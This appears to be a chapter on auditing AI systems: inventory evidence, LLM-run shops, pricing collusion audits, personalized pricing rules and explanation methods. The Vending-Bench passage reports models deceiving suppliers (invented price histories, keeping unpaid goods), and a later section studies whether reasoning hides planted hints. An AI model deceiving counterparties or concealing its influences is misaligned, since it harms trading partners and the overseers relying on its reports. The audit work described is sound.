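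Switching prices has a similar problem. Suppose a shop sells 140 units in a discount week and 60 in the following full-price week, because customers stocked up. The discount only led customers to buy earlier, but comparing the two weeks suggests that it more than doubled sales. The average is 100 a week, which may be what the shop would have sold without any discount. Customers can also take months to learn to wait for discounts, and a company could measure that better by keeping whole regions on one pricing policy for a long time.

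A company can also measure interference directly. It might put 10% of products on the new policy in some regions and 90% in others, choosing both the regions and the products at random. If products still on the old policy sell worse in the 90% regions, the products on the new policy are probably taking some of their sales.

### Grading Alibaba's evidence

Alibaba produced several kinds of evidence as it released its ordering network, none of it from a randomized trial. Xie and colleagues report the results using the company's two usual measures, the stockout rate (the share of days on which a product sells out) and turnover time (how long stock sits unsold).

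| Period | Products on the new policy | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10% of imported products, chosen because they were problematic | The other 90%, before and after | Stockout rate down 0.83%, turnover time down 9.53 days |
| April 2025 | All imported and 87% of domestic products | A simulation of the old policy | Turnover time down 1 day for imported and 2 days for domestic products, no distinguishable change in stockouts |
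| July and August 2025 | All imported products | The same months of 2024 | Turnover time down 20%, stockouts reportedly not noticeably worse |
| October 2025 | All products, in over 1 million product-warehouse pairs | None | Full coverage |

The July 2024 pilot used difference-in-differences. If turnover time fell by 12 days for the pilot products and by 2.5 days for the others, the policy's estimated effect would be the difference, a reduction of 9.5 days. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a busy month. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the policy, which is hard to believe when one group consists of the worst cases.

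Suppose, as an extreme example, that every product has the same long-run turnover time of 40 days, with random monthly variation (standard deviation 10 days). The worst tenth in any month will average about 57.5 days. The next month they will fall back to about 40 with no change in policy, while the others rise slightly from 38. A difference-in-differences estimate would show a gain of almost 20 days, twice what Alibaba found. Products with lasting problems would fall back much less, so some of Alibaba's gain may well be real. The pilot shows that the policy could manage real products without obvious damage, but it is poor evidence of the size of the benefit, especially for ordinary products, which had less room to improve. Alibaba could have learned far more by listing the same problematic products and applying the policy to a random half of them.

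The April 2025 figures cover nearly everything, so they don't depend on a favourable selection. For imported products the gain shrank to one day. The simulation of the old policy used Alibaba's actual delivery times for that month, which makes it better than a replay with idealised deliveries. However, the gain is the difference between a real result and a simulated one, so any error in the simulator becomes an error in the estimated gain. If the simulator overstated the old policy's turnover time by one day, that error alone would explain the whole gain on imported products. An auditor should first check whether the simulator can reproduce the new policy's actual results for that month.

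The detailed results are plausible. Domestic products gained more, which Xie and colleagues attribute partly to the cruder policy previously used for them. Turnover time fell by about four days for the best-selling domestic products and by less than a day for the slowest. But Xie and colleagues give no margins of error, so stockouts could have risen slightly even though they report "no distinguishable difference". Alibaba estimates that it cut its stock by 350 million yuan and saves about 13 million yuan a year in the cost of capital. Both estimates depend on this comparison and on an assumed average stock of 5 billion yuan.

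The year-on-year comparison is the weakest evidence about cause. Suppliers, products and demand can all change in a year, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously control for these changes, though they chose two calm months without major promotions. The 2024 figures may also include the pilot products, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The comparison is more useful as some reassurance that a new version of the policy doesn't cause a sudden rise in stock, since Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every six weeks or so and the summer of 2025 included retrainings.

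Full coverage shows that the system can work at that scale and that managers trust it, but it doesn't measure how well the system performs. It also leaves no products for a live comparison. Amazon's randomized trial was far smaller, but it is better evidence of what a policy caused than anything in Alibaba's rollout.

### Why trials miss rare harm

Even an excellent randomized trial mostly measures averages. Suppose a new policy earns an extra 0.60 per order, but one order in 50,000 goes wrong and costs 50,000. Those disasters cost 1 per order on average, so the company would lose money by adopting the policy. A trial of 10,000 orders has an 82% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the policy would look profitable.

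A clean record does put a limit on how common failures can be. If each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

If n orders pass without a disaster, the 95% upper confidence limit p on the disaster rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This means 10,000 orders without a disaster are compatible with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a company like Alibaba, which makes at least a million ordering decisions a week, could have 300 disasters a week. To rule out more than one a year, it would need about three years' worth of orders at full scale without a disaster.

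The rule also assumes that staff would notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The company should define a failure before the trial, because it's easy to decide afterwards that a bad order was bad luck. The calculation still works if there is one failure, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. A wrong holiday date or a corrupted data feed can spoil every order on the same day, so for such failures the auditor should count days or weeks instead of orders. A 26-week trial with no system-wide failure puts an upper bound of about 11% on the weekly chance of one, however many products the trial covers. If no port closed during those weeks, the trial provides almost no evidence of how the policy would handle a closure. Engineers have to test such cases with artificial data and limit the damage with safeguards such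 as a maximum order size.

### Shops run by language models

Some recent live trials have put a language model in charge of an entire small business. The model works as an agent, meaning it can act through tools such as email, a web browser and a payment system. The trials have no comparison group, so they can't show how much better or worse a person would have done. They are more useful as a record of mistakes that nobody had thought to test for.

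In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the company's Claude model, named Claudius, ran a shop in its San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius lost money and sold tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. In the second phase, with newer models, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became more realistic.

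Anthropic thinks the required checks were among the most effective changes. But it also changed the model, the tools and the number of shops, while staff grew tired of pressing for discounts, so the trial can't separate these effects. After Anthropic added a second agent as manager, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so tracking only discounts would have been misleading. An employee also caught a problem that wouldn't have shown up in sales figures. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until the employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

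Andon Labs, the start-up that worked with Anthropic on the project, has since opened larger businesses. In April 2026 it gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, $21,000 to run a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that by May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. An Andon Labs employee suggested that earlier orders no longer fit within the text the model can consider at once. Alibaba's network is less prone to this error because it receives data on current stock and incoming shipments with every decision.

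Some of the early spending was on setup, but the café has not recovered. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café's revenue.

The company's San Francisco shop has similar trouble. An agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, chooses the products and sets the prices. Its early mistakes included buying too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). By September its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and a visiting reporter found an odd mix of board games, paperbacks and soap dispensers, and no other customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes the reporter's complaint that the experiment was not set up to give proper results. The complaint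 is fair, since a human manager might also have struggled to make either business profitable in its first months.

The latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, compared three leading models, each of which started five online businesses. It reported in December that all 15 businesses had lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) puts their total revenue at $826 from 12 sales and their total loss at $2,742, before the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too literally. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost an average of $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256.

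A 77-hour trial rewards inactivity, much as a short ordering trial rewards a policy for running down stock. Five businesses per model are also too few to rank the models reliably. First and second place are only about 1.3 standard errors apart, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Models do far better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra started with $500 and finished with an average of $15,515. The real businesses were a different and much shorter task, so the difference in results doesn't measure the simulator's error. Some of the money made in simulation came from deception. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use in negotiations. GPT-6 Sol,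 the most profitable of the three, kept goods it had not paid for, which a trial that recorded only profit would have counted as a gain.

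## Auditing pricing algorithms for collusion and unfair treatment

A pricing system can pass a test of profit by making customers worse off. If the software at two neighbouring petrol stations settles on prices well above what competition would produce, both stations earn more, and this will count as a success in a backtest or live trial that measures profit. Charging more to people who can't easily shop elsewhere will also count as a success. An audit of a pricing system therefore also has to test how the system responds to competitors and how it treats customers. Like calibration checks, some of these tests need no account of the system's reasoning.

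### Evidence that algorithms can raise prices

Prices are competitive here if no seller could earn more by changing its own price while the others kept theirs. Sellers who together keep prices above that level are colluding. They may have agreed to do so, or each may have learned that undercutting the others starts a price war.

In the best-known simulation, from a paper that first appeared in 2019, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let two copies of a simple learning algorithm set prices against each other. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*, each copy learned by trial and error to answer a price cut with a far larger one. The threat of a price war kept prices high, although nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude.

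*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a 2022 re-examination of the simulations, which concluded that they were not enough to show that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies. Another study found that prices can look collusive because the algorithms explored too few alternatives. Customers pay the high price either way, but too little exploration is easier to fix than learned collusion.

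The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In a 2020 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed only with each other, prices rose substantially after both switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Stations don't adopt software at random, so some other change at the same time may have raised prices, but the finding is harder to dismiss than a simulation result.

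In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that the software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. Because this allegation is about landlords coordinating through a shared supplier, it offers little evidence on whether separate algorithms drift towards high prices by themselves. San Francisco responded by banning algorithms from rent-setting altogether. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, object that such a ban also removes software that makes the market more competitive.

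American courts generally require proof of an express agreement before they find illegal collusion. Rivals who reach high prices just by watching each other have not broken the law. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1988 that such pricing is undesirable but that a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors are likely to react. Two learning algorithms could arrive at the same prices without any conversation that a prosecutor could find.

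### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose auditing the seller's own sales data. They considered inspecting the source code, but a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour. Running the software on test cases can cover only a tiny share of the situations it will meet. Software can also behave well only while being tested, as Volkswagen's did in emissions checks.

One audit for collusion relies on the restraint that collusion requires. A colluding seller could earn more today by undercutting its rivals but holds back, whereas a competitive seller would take the extra profit. If an auditor finds in the records that a seller kept passing up such profit, the seller was not responding to its market as a competitive seller would.

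Calibrated regret measures the profit passed up. It is the average amount per round that a seller lost by not replacing each price it used with the best alternative for those same occasions. If the seller's unit cost is c and it would have sold x(p) units at price p in a given round, then

calibrated regret = (1/T) × sum over each price p of the largest total gain, over all prices q, from charging q instead of p,

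where T is the number of rounds and the gain in one round is (q − c) × x(q) − (p − c) × x(p). The calculation keeps rivals' prices as they were in that round. The auditor groups rounds by the price charged, much as a calibration check groups forecasts by their stated probability.

Suppose a shop's unit cost is 4. In every round it would sell 2 units at a price of 10 or 4 units at a price of 8, so it earns 12 at the higher price and 16 at the lower. The shop charges 10 in 60 rounds and 8 in 40. Replacing each 10 with an 8 would have gained 4, and replacing the 8s would have gained nothing. Its calibrated regret is

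(60 × 4 + 40 × 0) / 100 = 2.4 per round.

A simpler measure, external regret, compares what the seller earned with what it would have earned by always charging the best single price. This can miss collusion by a seller who knows something about demand. Suppose half of the shop's rounds are quiet and half are busy. In a quiet round it would sell 3 units at a price of 6 and none at 8 or 10. In a busy round it would sell 5 units at 6, 4 at 8 or 2 at 10. The shop charges 6 in quiet rounds and 10 in busy ones, earning 9 per round on average. No single price would have averaged more than 8, so the shop has no external regret. But it could have earned 4 more in each busy round by charging 8 instead of 10. That averages 2 over all rounds, so its calibrated regret is 2.

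The 2025 paper shows that external regret can fail as a test even when no seller has private information. A seller can get a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm to set prices above the competitive level, and both sellers will still have almost no external regret in the long run.

A seller can have low calibrated regret even if its prices change or match its rivals' prices. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more during the week because demand is higher, and an audit should not count that as collusion. A seller can also keep its regret low whatever its rivals do. If every seller does so, a theorem Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 implies that prices settle into an equilibrium that doesn't rely on threats.

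### What the seller has to record

Sales records show how much a shop sold at the price it charged, but the auditor also needs to know how much it would have sold at other prices. Hartline and colleagues ask the seller to log each round's price, the quantity sold, and the probability the software assigned to each possible price. The auditor then uses these records to estimate sales at the other prices by inverse-propensity weighting, a method also used to test new pricing policies on past data.

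The auditor estimates regret for every unit cost she considers plausible and uses the lowest estimate, which gives the seller the benefit of the doubt. She then adds a margin for random error, which is larger when the software rarely tries some of its prices. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target level r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below r will very probably pass, and one whose regret is above 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

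The number of rounds that is certain to be enough is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, p_max is the highest price, π is the lowest probability the software ever gives any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. Sales in each round range from 0 to 1, as when a single customer either buys or doesn't.

Suppose there are two prices, each with at least a 40% chance of being chosen in every round, the target is 5% of the highest price, and α is 5%. The formula gives about 199,000 rounds, or nearly 23 years for a shop that sets a price once an hour. With ten prices, each with at least a 2% chance, it gives 1.7 billion rounds.

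Trying prices at random more often shortens the audit but costs the seller money. To give each of ten prices a 2% chance, a seller could let the software choose at random in 20% of rounds. In the worst case, this would add 20% of the highest price to its regret, four times the target. Cutting the minimum chance to 0.1% limits the added regret to 1% but raises the required number of rounds to more than 600 billion. These figures come from a worst-case proof, and a better test might need far fewer rounds. The method would not suit a seller with infrequent sales, such as a car dealer. Hartline and colleagues think it suits online markets with very frequent sales.

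### The worst case consistent with the data

The original test required the software to give every possible price some chance of being chosen in every round. Many honest sellers don't do this. For example, a shop may always choose 2.99 over 3.00. Such sellers can take the 2025 version of the test, which applies a worst-case assumption to any price they never tried.

The auditor assumes that a higher price never increases sales, so at an untried price the seller could have sold at most as many units as at the nearest lower price it tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought.

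Suppose the shop with a unit cost of 4 could also have charged 9 but always gave that price zero probability. The data are consistent with sales of up to 4 units at 9, the same as at 8, for a profit of 20. Charging 9 would then have gained 8 in each of the 60 rounds at 10, and 4 in each of the 40 rounds at 8. The shop's regret rises from 2.4 to 6.4. If it would really have sold only 3 units at 9, its profit would have been 15, less than at 8, and its true regret would still be 2.4. The shop can show this by occasionally charging 9.

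This puts the burden of proof on the seller, and a competitive seller whose prices vary too little may fail the test. Hartline and colleagues prove that any test that reliably catches high regret must be this strict. It has to allow for the worst case consistent with the data, because the data would look the same if that case were true.

The new version can also work without logged probabilities if the software changes its behaviour slowly. In their place, the auditor uses how often the software recently charged each price. Nobody has yet devised a test to confirm from the data that the software changes slowly enough.

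### Why costs decide the verdict

The shop's regret of 2.4 is based on a unit cost of 4. If the unit cost were 7, the shop would earn 6 at a price of 10 and only 4 at a price of 8. Its mistake would then be charging 8, which earned it 2 less in each of 40 rounds, and its regret would be 0.8. With a regret limit of 1, the auditor would fail the same sales record at a unit cost of 4 and pass it at 7.

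The test uses the cost in the range that is most favourable to the shop, so a vague cost estimate makes the test even easier to pass. At a cost of 6, the shop earns 8 at either price and has no regret. An auditor who accepted any cost from 4 to 7 would therefore find nothing wrong. If invoices narrowed the range to 4 to 5, the lowest possible regret would be 1.2, and the shop would fail.

In the 2025 paper, the same thing happens with a real algorithm. Two simulated sellers, with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, used Q-learning, the type of algorithm that Calvano's team studied. After a million rounds they had usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. Prices were 18% to 20% higher, but the sellers' profits were only 6% to 7% higher. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an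 assumed cost of 0.3. With a limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost but pass if she thought 0.3 was plausible. The software had found prices that would be reasonable for a seller with higher costs, even though nobody had given it false ones.

That comparison leaves out the safety margin. If the software spread its 1% of random choices evenly over the 19 prices, the formula gives a margin of about 150, while the highest price was only 0.95. Every seller, honest or not, would have failed the full test. The idea behind the audit is well developed, but the statistics are not yet ready for most markets.

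Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable in each market, and that suppliers of pricing software log the costs their customers enter. Invoices won't always show a seller's full costs. For example, a hotel's cost of renting out its last room tonight includes the chance that a better-paying guest would have arrived later. The audit is also based on a model in which a seller's unit cost never changes.

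### High prices without threats

If collusion depends on threats, a regulator might try to permit only algorithms that can't make them. Work by the computer scientists Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and two colleagues suggests this would not be enough. In their model, one seller uses an algorithm that guarantees no calibrated regret. The other ignores its rival and picks each price at random, with fixed odds that favour very high prices.

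The second seller can't threaten anyone because it never reacts to anything. But since it usually charges high prices, the learning algorithm learns to do the same because that is more profitable, and the second seller profits by occasionally undercutting it. Prices can end up near the level a monopolist would choose. According to Quanta Magazine, the two sellers earn almost the same, and neither could do better by switching to a different algorithm. Buyers pay high prices even though neither seller has threatened the other or intended to collude.

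Hartline replies that the audit would catch the second seller. That seller would have earned more by replacing its highest prices, so its calibrated regret is high. Two sellers can't both have zero calibrated regret while charging more than competitive prices. The reply is correct, but a regulator then has to audit every seller in the market, because the learning seller would look innocent if audited alone.

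Roth replies that a seller can have regret by being "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. The audit would in effect require everyone to set prices competently. Hartline and colleagues think this is reasonable for firms that use pricing software, because these firms want to maximise profit and can easily find good algorithms. That seems fair for a national retailer but less so for a small online trader who keeps one price all year. Hartline also accepts that banning other algorithms would not prevent every bad outcome when algorithms compete with people.

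The larger dispute is about what a seller may take into account. The shop described earlier could raise its weekly profit from 400 to 420 by cutting its price, but would earn less than before once a rival matched the cut. A manager who foresees this will leave the price alone. Calibrated regret holds the rival's price fixed, so her decision counts as a regret of 20 a week. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they regard restraint based on a rival's expected reaction as collusion. But Breyer thought no court could sensibly order sellers to ignore how rivals are likely to react, so governments would probably need new law before they could punish sellers for failing the audit.

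A company can use the measure on itself without waiting for a new law. Its auditor knows the unit costs, which removes the test's greatest weakness, and can check which replacements cause the regret. If the shop would have gained by lowering its prices, as it would at a unit cost of 4, she should find out why the software didn't lower them. If it would have gained by raising them, as at a cost of 7, the software may be setting prices badly, but it isn't overcharging anyone.

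### Test shoppers

Pricing software can treat customers unfairly even in a competitive market. Personalized pricing sets a customer's price using data about her, such as her location or past purchases. It differs from dynamic pricing, in which the price changes for everyone with supply and demand.

Outsiders can look for personalized pricing by using matched test shoppers. Two people or accounts that differ in only one respect, such as the phone they use, request the same product from the same shop at the same moment. A difference in price suggests personalized pricing, but it could also arise because the shop is testing prices at random.

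In 2025, Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups found that shoppers using the grocery delivery company Instacart saw different prices for identical products at the same stores. Instacart said it had assigned shoppers to price groups at random, without using personal data, and then ended the tests (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*).

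With enough pairs of shoppers, testers can tell whether price differences come from chance or from treating groups differently. Suppose a shop shows each visitor a price of 9 or 10 at random. About half of all pairs will see different prices, even if both shoppers are identical. But over many pairs, the average gap between users of expensive phones and users of cheap ones will be close to zero. If expensive phones raised the average price by 0.10, or about 1%, testers would need roughly 390 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. They should also send out some pairs of identical shoppers to measure how much prices vary by chance.

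A test is much easier when the suspected trigger is something one shopper can change. California prosecutors sued Target in 2022, alleging that its app raised prices once shoppers entered a store. A tester could check this by comparing the app's price for the same product on the same phone at home and then in the store. Target agreed to pay $5 million and to stop using location technology to raise prices, but said it had not personalized prices and that its prices can vary between stores and the app.

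Price records can also weaken a suspicion. Researchers who tracked prices at one grocery chain after it introduced electronic shelf labels found virtually none of the busy-time price increases that many shoppers fear the labels will allow. This finding is not evidence about prices in an app.

### Comparing groups and seeing inside

Test shoppers usually reveal little about how a system treats its real customers, because a new account has no purchase history, while a company can have many years of data on a regular customer's habits. Outsiders also don't see coupons sent to other people, the data behind a price, or the probabilities that a regret test requires.

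A company's own auditor can compare the prices that different groups of customers paid, but has to allow for what they bought and when. Suppose a ride costs 20 at rush hour and 10 at other times. One group takes 80% of its rides at rush hour and pays 18 on average, while another takes 20% and pays 12. The gap of 6 comes entirely from the time of travel, since everyone pays the same at any given hour.

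However, adjusting for too much can hide real unfairness. If the software charges more in districts where most residents belong to one ethnic group, a comparison within each district will show no gap. The auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment for district. Whether the district is a fair reason to charge more is a question for the company and the law that no statistical test can answer.

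She can also send the software the same request twice, changing only one item of personal data. This shows directly whether that item affects the price. But deleting a sensitive item, such as race, doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because other data may reveal it, as chest X-rays reveal a patient's race.

### American rules on personalized prices

On 19 August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, set out its position on personalized pricing in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The agency concedes that Congress has not given it the power to ban the practice outright. It relies instead on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices.

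Under the proposal, a business that personalizes a price where customers would reasonably expect everyone to pay the same should clearly disclose that the price is personalized, on what basis, and using what types of data. Telling a customer that a price was "specially selected" for her would not be enough, but an accurate statement that it reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her past purchases through the same account, probably would be.

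The FTC lists practices that would raise concerns without such disclosure. They include a grocery chain that charges more to deliver milk to a home with several children, a hotel that charges more because it believes a guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride company that charges more because the customer doesn't have a competitor's app on her phone. A company could turn each example into a test of its own software. If the price rises when the auditor adds children to the household data, the company has something to disclose, even if nobody wrote a rule about children. Naming the basis for a price is harder when the software draws on hundreds of weak signals, and the FTC doesn't explain how to do it in that case.

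The proposal takes no position on whether a personalized price can be unfair when the company has fully disclosed it. It would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a breach of existing law in any case it brought. The FTC announced that its commissioners had approved the proposal for public comment by a 2–0 vote. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports that the comment period was extended to 25 September. Durbin and D'Innocenzio still described it as a proposal in mid-October.

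The agency is also collecting evidence, because it doesn't know how widespread the practice is. A 2025 report by its staff found that suppliers of tools for tailoring prices and promotions had at least 250 clients. On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered companies to explain how they set prices and pay. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, names nine: Delta, United, JetBlue, Lyft, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. Each has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the answers are due around mid-December. The orders are part of a market study and don't imply that any of the nine broke the law.

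Smalley (2026) reports in *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* that the FTC wants the "inputs, tools and procedures" that ride and delivery companies use to adjust customers' prices and workers' pay. Test shoppers can't obtain any of this. But the agency can't tell from a list of inputs how much each one affects a price, so it would learn more if it could also run the software on test cases.

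States and cities have gone further than the federal government. Maryland and New Jersey have restricted the use of shoppers' personal data to set grocery prices, with exceptions for certain loyalty discounts, and Connecticut's restrictions cover a broader range of retail purchases. Legislators in at least 30 states considered pricing bills in 2026. New York's legislature passed a ban covering certain products and sent it to the governor, as Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reported in June. In November the New York City Council approved a wider ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods and services. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* calls it the second such ban by an American city.

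Some officials are relying on existing laws. California's attorney general is examining how the state's privacy act applies to personalized prices (WilmerHale, *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing*, 2026). In May, 16 state attorneys general urged the FTC to make food delivery platforms disclose personalized prices (Dreid, *AGs Seek Crackdown On Customized Food Pricing*, 2026).

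These rules call for different audits. A disclosure rule requires the auditor to check that the company's notice matches the data its software uses. A ban requires her to show that personal data doesn't affect the price, even through other data that reveal the same facts. Neither kind of rule covers two algorithms that charge every customer the same excessive price.

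## Explanations, structured policies and concepts extracted from models

A company that must disclose the basis for a price needs some account of how its software set that price. An auditor also wants one, because outcomes can take months to collect. The company can produce an explanation after the decision, build the policy so that people can read part of it, or try to extract what the network has learned and teach it to its staff. Each method gives an auditor some evidence, though usually less than it seems to.

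### Dividing a decision among its inputs

A post hoc explanation is an account of a decision produced after the decision is made. For a network that outputs only a number, it is usually a feature attribution, which divides the number among the inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players.

Suppose an ordering policy buys 100 units of ice cream in an ordinary week, but 190 in a week with a promotion and a hot forecast. An auditor can run the policy on every combination of the two inputs.

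| Promotion | Hot forecast | Order |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100 |
| Yes | No | 150 |
| No | Yes | 120 |
| Yes | Yes | 190 |

If the auditor adds the promotion first, it raises the order by 50. If she adds it after the hot forecast, it raises the order by 70, from 120 to 190. The promotion's Shapley value is the average, 60. The hot forecast adds either 20 or 40, so its value is 30, and the two values add up to the whole increase of 90.

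With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which she could add them. For input i out of d inputs, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = sum over every set S of the other inputs of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the policy's output when only those inputs are present. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In a test that Xie and colleagues describe, Alibaba's ordering network received 190 numbers about each product and its market, apart from stock levels. These 190 numbers have about 10⁵⁷ subsets, so software can only estimate the values from a sample.

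Shapley values describe only the policy. A value of 60 for the promotion means that the promotion added 60 units to the policy's order, but customers may not buy 60 more units.

### When inputs rise and fall together

The Shapley formula needs the policy's output when some inputs are missing, but a network needs a value for every input, so the software has to supply the missing ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common ways to do this. The software can insert a fixed reference value such as zero. It can draw the missing values at random from other records, which gives marginal Shapley values. Or it can draw them only from records that match the known inputs, which gives conditional Shapley values. The marginal and conditional methods agree only if the inputs are independent of each other.

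Suppose hot weather and heavy traffic to the product's web page always occur together, in half of all weeks. The policy orders 200 units when traffic is heavy and 100 when it is light, and does not use the weather. Its average order is 150. This week is hot and traffic is heavy, and the policy orders 200 units, so an explanation has to account for the 50 units above average.

Under the marginal method, software given only the weather draws the traffic at random and gets an average order of 150. The weather adds nothing, so the method attributes all 50 units to the traffic. Under the conditional method, hot weather implies heavy traffic, so the weather alone produces an order of 200. The method therefore attributes 25 units to each input, although the policy never uses the weather.

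Neither result is a mistake. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal method for explaining a model and the conditional method for exploring relationships in the data. An auditor who wants to know whether pricing software uses a customer's postcode therefore needs the marginal method, because the conditional method could attribute much of the price to the postcode even if the software ignored it.

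But the marginal method runs the policy on combinations that never occur, such as cold weather with heavy traffic, and some may be physically impossible. A network's output for such cases can be arbitrary, yet it still counts towards the average.

Conditional values also depend on which inputs the company lists, as *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes. If the company adds humidity, which always rises with the other two and which the policy also ignores, the traffic's share falls from 25 to about 17. A company could therefore make a sensitive input look minor by listing several near copies of it. *WeightedSHAP* (2022) shows that Shapley values can also rank inputs wrongly, giving the less influential of two inputs the larger value, and that this becomes more common as their correlation rises.

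Switching to another type of attribution doesn't solve the problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that many explanation methods face the same ambiguity. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They also cite attacks that change an attribution almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. An auditor should therefore choose the method, and how it fills in missing inputs, before anyone sees the results.

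### Changing one input to check an attribution

A counterfactual check changes an input and runs the policy again. If the auditor cancels the ice cream promotion but leaves the hot forecast, the order falls by 70, from 190 to 120, while the promotion's Shapley value was 60. The figures differ because the Shapley value averages the promotion's effect over hot and ordinary weeks, while the check measures it in the week that actually happened.

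The difference can be much more serious. Suppose a promotion raises the order by 20 in mild weather and lowers it by 20 in hot weather. Its Shapley value in a hot week is zero, even though cancelling it would raise that week's order by 20. So a Shapley value of zero doesn't prove that the software ignores an input. Because an input's effect can depend on the other inputs, an auditor testing whether having children affects the prices a household is charged should repeat the test on many different customers.

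The same check can separate the effects of inputs that always move together. An auditor can give the policy a hot week with light traffic. A policy that ignores the weather will order 100 units, while one that relies on it will order 200. A backtest could not distinguish these policies, because they would have placed identical orders in every past week. But they would behave very differently if a fault stopped the website from counting visitors.

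She should choose plausible cases, because she learns little from a network's answer to an absurd one. She also can't test every combination of 190 inputs. Attribution can suggest which inputs to change first, provided that she tests sensitive inputs whatever their attribution scores.

### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it gives a price. That reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers test this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

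In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in total. One kind of hint exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs.

Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of those runs. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that stores only its model's final answers would therefore lose most of this evidence.

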